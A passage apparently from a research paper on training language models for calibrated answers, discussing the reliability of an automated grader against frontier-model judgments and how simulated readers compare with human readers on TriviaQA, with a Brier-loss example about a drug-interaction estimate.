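Matching an answer to a list also needs a judge, which brings back some of the verifier problems discussed earlier. Ryu and colleagues compared their training grader with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 answers. The correlation was 0.72 for whether an answer met a criterion and 0.70 for factual correctness. It was only 0.53 when they asked the grader directly which sentences were necessary, so they built the credit system. The grader also relied on its own medical knowledge instead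 of retrieved evidence, so it could share the misconceptions of the model it was training.

A simulated reader can also differ from a real one. Band and colleagues tested this with people on TriviaQA and got similar results. With human readers, the trained model had an accuracy of 60.1% and an ECE of 0.116, compared with 64.7% and 0.108 in simulation. But most of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which are hard to misread. People might disagree much more about what "I believe" or "fairly sure" means.

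Readers in that experiment were also told to ignore what they already knew. Outside an experiment, readers have their own defaults. A pharmacist may already put the chance of the drug interaction at 0.25. Leaving the model's estimate of 0.30 out of the answer then raises that reader's expected Brier loss by only about 0.003. For a patient who starts at 0.02, the same omission raises it by 0.078, about thirty times as much. A developer who sets one default for everyone has to decide which of these readers the answer is for.
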